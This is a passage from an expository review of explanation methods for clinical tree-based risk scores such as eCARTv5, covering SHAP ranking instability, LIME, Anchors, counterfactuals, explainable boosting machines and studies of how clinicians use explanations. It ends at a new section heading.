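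The main experiment in the study that introduced DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) used simulated data with 5,000 observations and 50 variables in ten groups of five. The researchers repeated it 50 times at each level of correlation within the groups. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from different runs, where 1 means identical rankings. DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages the SHAP values of about a dozen that differ from one another in how they use the variables.

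| Method | Stability at correlation 0 | At 0.9 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One sequence of about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The long sequence was the least stable, as hypothesized, and its stability fell the most as correlation rose. But it was also the least stable with no correlation, and its prediction error at a correlation of 0.9 was higher than DASH's (0.733 against 0.591), so part of its instability may come from being a poorer model. A second experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. As the team added trees to a single sequence, importance concentrated steadily on one variable in the group, but it stayed evenly spread when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees.

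The differences in the table are small, but they can be much larger on real data. The Wisconsin breast cancer dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 samples, including radius, perimeter and area, which are nearly redundant. On this dataset, the best tuned model had a stability of 0.376, compared with 0.862 for averaging over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. A random forest, whose trees do not depend on one another, reached 0.922.

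### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), proves that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one variable above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of variables, with no ties.

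The theorem has one assumption, the Rashomon property. This property holds if, for any two variables in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and some other model gives the second a larger one. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally accurate models that describe the same data differently.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must order haemoglobin and haematocrit, say with haemoglobin first. Because it is stable, this order is the same for every model. But some model gives haematocrit the larger attribution, and a ranking faithful to that model must put haematocrit first, which is a contradiction. Starting with haematocrit first leads to the same contradiction. The argument applies to both a single patient's values and a global ranking.

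The proof's practical relevance depends on whether clinical models satisfy its assumption and how often the order flips when they do. If two variables are exactly interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each order is equally likely. Otherwise, the flip rate depends on the average gap between their importances relative to how much that gap varies between trained models. When the average gap equals one standard deviation, about 16% of models reverse the order. At two standard deviations, about 2% do.

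Real variables are seldom exact duplicates, and two highly correlated variables can still keep a stable order if their importance differs. In the breast cancer data, the measures of the largest perimeters and the largest areas have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 boosted models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and their order flipped 2% of the time. Some of the measured instability arose because the test patients changed with each seed. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test set fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

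The theorem also applies to random forests. A random forest tends to divide importance almost equally between duplicate variables, so neither scores misleadingly higher than the other, but the order of two nearly equal scores can still change.

### How often clinical rankings flip

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 variables and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

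The survey presents 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models are often too few to catch a borderline pair. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, the survey detects it only 32% of the time. But the survey can also overcount, since one pair is enough to make a dataset count and a large dataset has hundreds of pairs. A pair with a true rate of 5% crosses the threshold by chance 7.5% of the time, so among 100 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one almost certainly would. The survey is good evidence that some pair usually flips, but not that two thirds of rankings are wrong about the most important variables.

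The evidence on clinical data is limited. In a separate group of nine datasets labelled as healthcare, six were unstable, but one of the nine concerns software defects. The others are mostly teaching datasets, far smaller than eCARTv5's training data. More data reduces chance differences between samples but cannot separate two variables that carry the same information.

Rare outcomes and missing values in hospital records probably make rankings less stable. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when half the cases had the outcome, and all 20 were unstable when one case in six did. In another simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20 out of 20. Churpek and colleagues balanced eCARTv5's training data, which may help with rare outcomes, but many laboratory values are missing on a ward because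 nobody ordered the test.

Ward scores also use several variables derived from one measurement, such as the highest respiratory rate and its recent trend. Caraker and colleagues simulated measurements over time and computed such variables from them. The ranking was unstable for 8 of 30 pairs of variables from the same source, and one measurement and its moving average swapped places about half the time.

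A hospital that keeps running the same version of a model will get the same explanation values for the same patient every time, provided the software also keeps its background data fixed. The ranking of variables becomes a problem when the manufacturer retrains the model, or when someone treats it as a finding about the disease.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up on a complete ranking. Developers train several models independently, average the SHAP values, and report two variables as tied if the models do not clearly separate them. For each pair, they divide the average difference in importance by its standard error and count a result below 1.96 as a tie. Five models are enough for a first check, and 25 are enough for the average itself.

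In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, it cut the rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but the team had only 50 to draw on, so the averages it compared may have contained the same models. According to the paper's formula, bringing the rate for this pair down to 5% would take about 120 models. For such a pair, it is more honest to report a tie than to rank one variable above the other.

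Averaging has a drawback in patient care because the average does not describe the model that produced the patient's score. If the hospital's model uses only haematocrit, an average that credits haemoglobin equally misrepresents that model. Averaging can also give more credit to variables that don't affect the outcome. In a simulation where only one of two variables affected the outcome, the best single model gave the other 6.8% of the credit at a correlation of 0.9, and DASH gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

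A simpler remedy is to report correlated variables as a group. In the first haemoglobin and haematocrit example, the contribution of each variable differs between the two trees, but the pair contributes +0.15 in both. A display showing "anaemia measures: +0.15" would be faithful to either tree and would not change if the manufacturer replaced one with the other.

### Older objections and the replies to them

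In 2020, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that Shapley values are a poor measure of importance whichever way the software fills in missing variables. The conditional version can assign importance to a variable the model never uses, and the background version depends on unrealistic inputs.

Dominik Janzing and colleagues defended the background version on causal grounds in 2020. A programmer can change a model's haemoglobin input without changing its haematocrit input, even if the two change together in a real body. On this view, running the model on unrealistic combinations is the right way to find out what it does, and crediting an input the model doesn't use is a mistake. Hugh Chen and colleagues took a middle position that year, arguing that the background version suits people who want to understand the model and the conditional version suits those who want to understand the data.

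Janzing's defence is sound if the aim is faithfulness to the model. The value of −0.20 for a low haematocrit correctly reflects a tree that has learned from laboratory errors. A developer would want to see that value, but a doctor treating an anaemic patient would have no use for it.

In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, SHAP values may be no better than guessing for questions like whether slightly more potassium would raise the predicted risk. The theorem also covers other methods that divide the whole difference between the prediction and a baseline among the inputs and are additive across models. A Shapley value compares the patient with a baseline, so it can be large and positive whether the model's curve is rising or falling at the patient's own potassium level.

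This is a worst-case result, and a particular clinical model may be much better behaved, but a user who sees only the SHAP values cannot tell whether it is. Günther and colleagues, who earlier proved that local attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, therefore want providers to state which conclusions a given explanation supports. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model on suitably changed inputs.

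### What a doctor may misread

SHAP values are most easily misread as the effect of changing a variable. In the earlier lactate tree, path-dependent SHAP attributes +0.21 of the patient's predicted risk of 0.60 to a systolic pressure of 90 mmHg. The prediction would fall by 0.40, not 0.21, once the pressure reached 100, and would not change if the pressure rose only to 98. Lactate has a SHAP value of +0.24, but lowering it to 2 would cut the prediction by 0.55.

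A doctor may also mistake an input with a large attribution for a cause of the illness. Delivered oxygen ranks second among eCARTv5's inputs, and it may well top the local explanation for a patient receiving a lot of it. The model uses oxygen as a sign of how ill the patient is. Nurses gave it because the patient was already short of breath, and it is not making the patient deteriorate.

Clinicians could also easily make the mistake of using SHAP values to choose treatments. Suppose a temperature of 39.5 °C has a SHAP value of +0.08. Paracetamol would lower the temperature and probably the model's score, but it would not treat the infection. If the team took the lower score as a sign of recovery, they might delay antibiotics. Reducing a patient's oxygen to improve the score would be even worse.

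A value of zero can mislead too. If a model uses only haematocrit, haemoglobin receives a value of zero, however severe the anaemia. A doctor could read this as evidence that the patient's low haemoglobin does not matter, when the model is getting the same information from haematocrit.

### What causal versions of SHAP add

Several versions of SHAP are designed to make attributions better reflect cause and effect. Most need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer partly through smoking and body mass index. Standard SHAP treats all three as separate inputs, so it can't show that part of the effect attributed to smoking originates with the genetic variant.

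| Variant | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Can count only the orders in which causes come before their effects | At least a partial causal order |
| Causal Shapley values | Fills in missing variables as they would be after an intervention, and separates direct from indirect effects | A complete causal graph |
| Shapley Flow | Gives credit to the arrows instead of the variables | A causal graph |
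| Causal SHAP | Estimates the graph from data and weights variables by their estimated effect on the outcome | Data from which the graph can be recovered |

Hospitals rarely have a complete causal graph, so Ng and colleagues estimate one. Their method first links every pair of variables, then deletes a link if statistical tests show that the two variables are independent given certain others. It then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can and uses regressions to estimate the strength of each. When a variable is missing, the method draws a value that fits the variable's causes in the graph, which should prevent implausible combinations such as a haemoglobin of 7 with a haematocrit of 45%. Finally, it multiplies each variable's Shapley value by that variable's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they still add up to the prediction.

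These steps rest on strong assumptions. The graph search assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the recorded variables, but frailty affects many measurements on a ward and is often not recorded as a variable. The regressions assume straight-line relationships, but both low and high potassium are dangerous. Some arrows fit the data equally well in either direction. Caraker and colleagues show that their impossibility theorem applies here too, so no method can choose a direction for every such arrow and be both stable and faithful to each dataset.

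The weighting step also makes the explanation less faithful to the model. A variable with no causal path to the outcome gets an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it heavily, and the rescaling distributes its share among the other variables. Suppose a risk score depends on the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test, because doctors order tests at night mainly for patients who worry them. Causal SHAP could give the hour zero and assign its share to the blood results, which would hide the shortcut from the people checking the model.

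## Rules, counterfactuals and boosted models that can be read directly

Shapley values divide a prediction among a patient's variables, but a clinician may want to know which conditions set off an alert or what change would have prevented it. Post hoc methods can provide this information for a tree ensemble. Developers can also restrict the ensemble itself so that people can read it without a separate explanation. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is the alternative closest to SHAP because it also gives each variable a number.

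### A linear model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without access to its internals. The software generates synthetic patients, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's prediction for synthetic patient z, π(z) is a weight that increases with z's similarity to the real patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of variables. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

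*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software handles patient records. The software divides each variable into four ranges that hold equal numbers of training patients. To create a synthetic patient, it picks a range at random for each variable, independently of the others, and draws a value from that range. It then weights the synthetic patient by exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of variables whose range differs from the real patient's and ν is the kernel width.

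The lactate tree from the Shapley examples shows how much the width matters. It predicts 0.05 if lactate is 2 or less. Above that, it predicts 0.60 if systolic pressure is under 100 and 0.20 otherwise. Suppose LIME uses two ranges per variable, split at the tree's cut-offs, to explain the patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 90.

| Width | Lactate | Pressure | Linear model's prediction (tree: 0.60) |
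|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | +0.35 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Default | +0.38 | +0.23 | 0.53 |
| Very narrow, no penalty | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.60 |

At a very wide setting, the coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values against the stable reference patient, and at a very narrow one they are the drops in risk from correcting each variable alone. Both describe the tree reasonably, but a chart that shows "pressure +0.23" gives the reader neither. The default is also less local than LIME's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for it gives 51% of the full weight to a synthetic patient who differs from the real one in every variable.

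A narrower kernel leaves few synthetic patients with much weight, so it is not a simple remedy. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest that classified wines and got zero for every variable at a kernel width of 0.1. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening the kernel made explanations more stable but less faithful near the patient. Garreau and von Luxburg found coefficients that changed sign with the width. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted.

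With trees, LIME and path-dependent SHAP can also give weight to a variable that doesn't affect the patient's prediction. For a patient with a lactate of 1 and a pressure of 90, the tree never tests pressure, and no change in pressure alone would alter the predicted risk. LIME at its default width still gives low pressure +0.17, because low pressure raises the risk of the synthetic patients with high lactate. Path-dependent SHAP has the same fault to a lesser degree, giving +0.06. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible in models with many variables.

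The explanation also depends on how the ranges are chosen. Two patients in the same ranges get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, but one extra breath a minute can move a patient into the next range and change the explanation completely. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's tests on a linear model, using five ranges instead of four reduced every coefficient to nearly zero, because the example they explained lay in the middle range, whose average was close to the average of the others.

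Sampling noise adds to this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs agreed closely, but a nurse who reopened the same chart could still see two variables swap places in the ranking.

### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They counted it as disagreement if the methods named different top variables, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve a disagreement either were arbitrary, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

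Those participants worked in technology and finance, but studies of medical data also find explanation methods disagreeing. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared the five variables that SHAP and LIME each ranked highest, using data from 615 people. The two lists shared between one and four variables, and three or four when the model was a tree ensemble. In a lung cancer comparison described in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), both methods ranked distant spread of the tumour first, but SHAP ranked spread to the lymph nodes second and LIME ranked the tumour's behaviour second.

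Other results are more favourable. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports the same top three variables from both methods. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of eye-movement signals, found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 for three tree ensembles but only 0.24 for a single tree. But it compared LIME's local explanations with SHAP's global ranking, which should differ somewhat even if both are faithful.

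Both methods query the same model, so if that model relied on a shortcut, both could identify the shortcut as important. The heart failure study therefore overstates the case when it treats the match as strong evidence that the three variables are the core predictors.

A better way to choose between them is to test each against the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data in Healthcare* (Santana-Velásquez, Salazar-Sánchez and Duitama, 2026) summarises a 2025 stroke benchmark by Karagoz and colleagues, in which removing the variables that SHAP ranked highest reduced the models' performance fastest. LIME's results fluctuated more, and its explanations were less stable.

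Speed is no reason to prefer LIME for trees either. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend it where computing SHAP values would take too long, but TreeSHAP computes them quickly for tree ensembles. In 2016, LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues up to three seconds to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, far longer than TreeSHAP took for an ensemble of that size.

Rare outcomes affect both methods. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) trained lung cancer models on British primary care records with different shares of cancer cases. The explanations for the same 100 patients changed significantly as cancer became rarer in the training data. If a model predicts almost no risk for most of LIME's synthetic patients, LIME's linear model has little variation to fit. But the training sets were all the same size, so the one with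 the smallest share of cancer cases had only 82, compared with 6,730 in the balanced set. Some of the change may therefore reflect poorer models.

### Rules for one patient

Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the list of numbers with a rule. It takes a patient, a model and a threshold that turns the risk into a yes or no. It returns a short set of conditions that the patient meets and that are nearly enough on their own to determine the model's answer.

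A rule's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions for which the model makes the same prediction as for this patient. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. The algorithm adds conditions until precision passes a target, often 95%, and searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass.

Suppose the lactate tree raises an alert at a risk of 0.5. Of the 100 training patients, 15 have a pressure under 100, and 10 of these set off the alert, so "pressure under 100" has a precision of 67%. "Lactate above 2" has a precision of only 25%. Together, the two conditions have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 10%.

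These figures count real patients, but the usual software estimates precision from synthetic ones, which it creates by taking random patients and overwriting the values named in the rule. If it set everyone's pressure below 100, the 40 patients with high lactate would set off the alert, and the precision of "pressure under 100" would be 40% instead of 67%. As with LIME and background SHAP, the estimate depends on combinations of values that may never occur on a ward.

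*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) applied Anchors to a neural network that predicts the same outcome as eCARTv5, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk. One rule required a lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21%, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. Air is 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition means only that the patient was receiving some extra oxygen. A nurse can check such a rule in seconds, but it does not show which condition matters most or how far the patient's risk is above the threshold.

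Anchors is also much less informative about patients who do not trigger an alert. About 95% of patients fall below a threshold set at the 95th percentile, so a rule with no conditions already has a precision of about 95%. In the stroke benchmark, Anchors was the worst of the nine methods at giving different explanations for different predicted classes.

### Rules for a whole forest

Rule extraction produces a global explanation. Every path from the top of a tree to a node is a rule, such as "lactate above 2 and blood pressure under 100". A tree four levels deep has up to 30 nodes below the top one, so 1,000 trees give up to 30,000 candidate rules. The software then discards rules that are rare, inaccurate or nearly identical to others, and keeps perhaps a few dozen.

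The meaning of the result depends on the target used to select and weight the rules. If the software fits the rules to the forest's predictions, they approximate the forest. RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, instead fits a linear model of the rules to the patients' actual outcomes. This produces a new model that a hospital could use in place of the forest.

A simpler approach is to train one decision tree to imitate the ensemble. In the stroke benchmark, explanations from these surrogate trees agreed best with three doctors' rankings, with a correlation of 0.62 to 0.63. SHAP's correlation was negative for tree-based models. This is evidence that the surrogate explanations are plausible, but it comes from only three doctors, and SHAP did better on the test of faithfulness. A surrogate that matches the ensemble for 90% of patients is wrong about the other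 10%, who may well be the unusual patients for whom a doctor most wants an explanation. Surrogate trees also share the instability of single trees.

### The smallest change that would cancel an alert

A counterfactual is a changed version of the patient's data that would have led the model to a different output. The software looks for the version x′ that is closest to the real patient x but falls below the alert threshold τ:

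minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < τ

The distance d needs a common scale, because 10 mmHg of pressure and 2 mmol/L of lactate are not comparable. One usual method is to divide each change by the variable's typical variation between patients. For the patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 90, either raising the pressure to 100 or lowering lactate to 2 would cancel the alert. If pressure typically varies by 20 and lactate by 1.5, the scaled changes are 0.5 and 1.33, so the software would return the smaller one, the change in pressure.

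For a neural network, the search can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the inputs lowers the score fastest. A tree ensemble has no useful gradient because its output moves only when a value crosses a cut-off. Researchers have developed several ways round this:

- Gabriele Tolomei and colleagues proposed feature tweaking in 2017. It finds the paths in individual trees that lead to the desired answer, moves the patient's values just past the cut-offs on each path, and keeps the smallest change that also flips the whole forest. It can miss the best answer, because that may combine cut-offs from several trees.
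- Integer programming describes the ensemble as a set of yes-or-no choices, with exactly one active leaf in each tree. Axel Parmentier and Thibaut Vidal used it in 2021 to find changes that are provably the smallest possible. The work grows with the number and depth of the trees.
- FOCUS, by Ana Lucic and colleagues, replaces each sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, so that the search can follow a gradient. The software then has to check the result on the original trees.

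All three methods tend to produce counterfactuals that lie just beyond a cut-off. If the manufacturer retrained the model and the cut-off moved from 100 to 102, a counterfactual with a pressure of 100 would no longer cancel the alert.

A ward patient's record is a set of time series, and changing single readings could produce an implausible history. CoMTE, a method for such data, copies whole series from other patients and searches for the fewest replacements that move the prediction across the threshold. Brown and colleagues drew the replacements from 100 random training patients, and their counterfactuals changed three to five variables. In one example, the alert disappeared after CoMTE substituted a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic pressure.

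CoMTE needs only the model's outputs, so it would also work on trees. For a model like eCARTv5, the software would have to recalculate the derived inputs, such as the highest respiratory rate of the past day, after every substitution. Each copied series is realistic because it comes from a real patient, but the combination may not be, for example if it combines one patient's low oxygen supply with another's severe breathlessness.

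The most obvious failure is a counterfactual that nobody could bring about, such as "the risk would be low if the patient were 48 instead of 75". Software can prevent this by fixing some variables and limiting the range of others. Alalawi used DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals for each patient, with demographic variables fixed and laboratory values restricted to permitted ranges.

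Even with age and sex fixed, a counterfactual can include harmful changes. Staff can easily turn down a patient's oxygen, as in the CoMTE example, but doing so could kill the patient. A list of permitted changes would need to exclude treatments and any variable that only reflects how ill the patient is, which leaves very little on a ward. It is therefore safer to use counterfactuals to describe where the model's threshold lies than to suggest care.

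### Boosted trees with one or two variables per term

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a boosted tree ensemble that developers restrict so that people can read it directly. Its formula on the log-odds scale is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ depends on one variable and each fⱼₖ on a selected pair. During training, the algorithm adds a small tree for each variable in turn, using only that variable, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. It then adds up the trees for each variable. The lactate trees, for example, form one curve that gives lactate's contribution at every level. The algorithm then fits the pairs in the same way, and each pair becomes a coloured grid.

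To score a patient, one reads a number from each curve and adds the numbers to β₀. Suppose β₀ is −2.9, a lactate of 4 adds 1.2, a pressure of 90 adds 0.9 and their combination adds 0.5. The total is −0.3, which converts to a risk of 43%. The model calculates the risk from these same contributions, so they are faithful by construction, and nobody has to decide what a missing variable means.

Correlated variables remain a problem. Training updates the curves for haemoglobin and haematocrit in turn, so it tends to split their shared effect between the two, and each curve understates the importance of anaemia. A model with 97 inputs also has up to 97 curves, and its designers may add dozens of pairs. A developer can inspect them all, but a nurse can't during a shift. Unlike an ordinary boosted tree, an EBM cannot represent an effect that depends on three variables at once.

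### The asthma case

The best-known argument for such models comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. If hospitals had used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent home patients like those who had survived because they were admitted. The researchers could not tell what other patterns of this kind the neural network had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

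In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 patients, using a forerunner of today's EBMs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe this as a black-box model's error, but researchers found it because they could read the models.

A SHAP plot might also have revealed the asthma effect to someone who looked for it. The EBM's greater advantage is that it is easier to repair. Doctors can delete or redraw the asthma term without changing the others. If developers removed asthma from an ordinary boosted model and retrained it, the model could learn the same pattern from a correlated variable, such as an inhaler prescription. Somebody still has to recognise that a term in the EBM is wrong before deleting it, and a less obvious error could pass unnoticed.

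The 2015 model can be read directly, yet it separated patients who died from those who survived slightly better than a random forest did, scoring 0.858 on the standard measure compared with 0.846.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched the original model for every patient could replace it, so a post hoc explanation must be wrong for some patients. Rudin also disputed that complex models are generally more accurate on records with meaningful variables. When many different models predict about equally well, a situation known as the Rashomon effect, at least one is likely to be simple.

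The first point applies fully to LIME and surrogate trees, which approximate the model. It is weaker against TreeSHAP, which computes a defined quantity exactly, although people often misinterpret that quantity. Whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on the task, and the evidence from clinical data is mixed.

Duell (2021), in *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, used synthetic records modelled on the English cancer registry.

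| Prediction task | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all patients | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| Death, lung cancer | 68% | 67% | 78% |
| Reduced drug dose, all patients | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Reduced drug dose, lung cancer | 67% | 62% | 71% |

The gap of 11 percentage points for deaths from lung cancer would matter in practice. But the EBM also did slightly worse than logistic regression on all four tasks, which is odd, because its curves can approximate straight lines. That suggests a problem with its settings or with how the study prepared the data, so the table probably overstates how much performance is lost by using a readable model. Results on synthetic patients also may not carry over to real ones.

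Alalawi's hepatitis study from July 2026 shows how easily such a comparison can reverse. The models were scored by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and counts each disease stage equally. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests each patient once, the boosted model LightGBM scored 0.684 and logistic regression 0.598. On a single held-out group of 123 people, logistic regression scored highest of the five models, at 0.790. Each disease stage had only 21 to 30 patients in the full dataset, so a few cases could change which model scored highest.

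The larger comparison between eCART versions favours boosting, but its readable model was also logistic regression. Logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, its coefficients describe only linear, independent contributions. An EBM can also fit curves. To find out how much worse a readable model would perform on a ward, a manufacturer could train an EBM on the same admissions and inputs as its boosted model and compare the two models' false alarms at the same rate of detected deteriorations.

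## How clinicians use explanations of risk scores

Clinicians may like an explanation but not follow the advice that comes with it, or follow the advice without making better decisions. Experiments therefore have to measure preference, acceptance and accuracy separately.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians at two academic medical centres to compare attributions, counterfactuals and rules. Each participant saw five synthetic ward patients whom the model had flagged as high-risk. Participants first ranked the five variables they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw an attribution chart, a CoMTE counterfactual and an Anchors rule in random order, and could revise their ranking after each one. They also rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

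| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of variables re-ranked afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, by statistically significant but small margins of around a fifth of a point on the rating scales. When participants rated each type of explanation as a whole at the end, attributions scored significantly higher only on how much they influenced which variables participants chose as important. Some of that influence may have come from the attribution charts showing more variables, 5.6 on average compared with 3.8 for the other explanations. They showed more because each chart included the five variables with the largest attributions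 plus any others that the counterfactual or the rule had used.

Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted more than one type of explanation together, and 30 preferred a chart of only the top few variables. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses' work follows protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do. If so, that is a problem for a score like eCARTv5, which nurses see on the ward.

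Unlike eCARTv5, the model in this study was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's readings in time order. Its attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients between a baseline patient and the real one. That method does not suit trees, so a tree-based score would use TreeSHAP. Charts from the two methods look similar enough that the preference for attributions probably carries over to tree ensembles, but the study did not test this.

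In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, that predicts a sudden worsening of heart failure from seven blood values. All 15 saw the same patient's prediction explained in three ways. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last.

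The interviews also show why this preference is weak evidence that SHAP is useful. Ten participants said the SHAP chart matched their own view of the case, which makes the chart plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Seven were unsure what the SHAP values meant. One cardiologist said, "I'd factor this into medication dosing", although a SHAP value does not predict what would happen if a treatment changed the variable. Some participants also mistook separate counterfactual scenarios for successive steps.

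*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, found that staff wanted explanations mainly to check predictions. They preferred whole-number percentages and found decimals and negative values confusing. A standard SHAP chart usually contains both, so simpler numbers might help. Staff also liked related variables to be grouped, which would reduce the instability that correlated variables cause in rankings.

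### Advice about blood transfusions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether explanations change what doctors decide. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with both a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers balanced the order of the formats.

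The team measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

The weight of advice is 0 if a doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. If a doctor first plans to give two units of blood, the software recommends four and the doctor settles on three, the weight is 0.5.

| Average | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
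|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score out of 100, all participants | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinical interpretation produced the highest acceptance. Faculty, the most senior group, gave the least weight to a bare result and changed the most. The differences were not significant among fellows or among doctors in surgical departments, whose average rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. Trust also increased with each addition, rising by four to six points in the three groups between the bare result and the full explanation, on a scale with a maximum of 40. Doctors who trusted the system more, or found it more usable, tended to accept more of its advice.

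None of these measures shows whether patients would have received the right amount of blood. Suppose a patient needs two units and a senior doctor plans to give two, but the software wrongly advises four. At a weight of 0.34, the doctor would order about 2.7 units on average. At 0.73, the weight for the explanation doctors liked best, the order would be about 3.5 units, which more than doubles the error.

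It is also unclear which part of the interpretation persuaded the transfusion doctors. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted explanations from Occlusion-1, a rival method, more than those from SHAP. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for format, and the remaining difference suggested that people preferred text to charts. The transfusion doctors may likewise have responded to the use of words, regardless of what the words added to the SHAP values. A fourth format that put the SHAP values into plain sentences, with no clinical interpretation, could have separated the two effects.

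### Insulin doses with real and shuffled explanations

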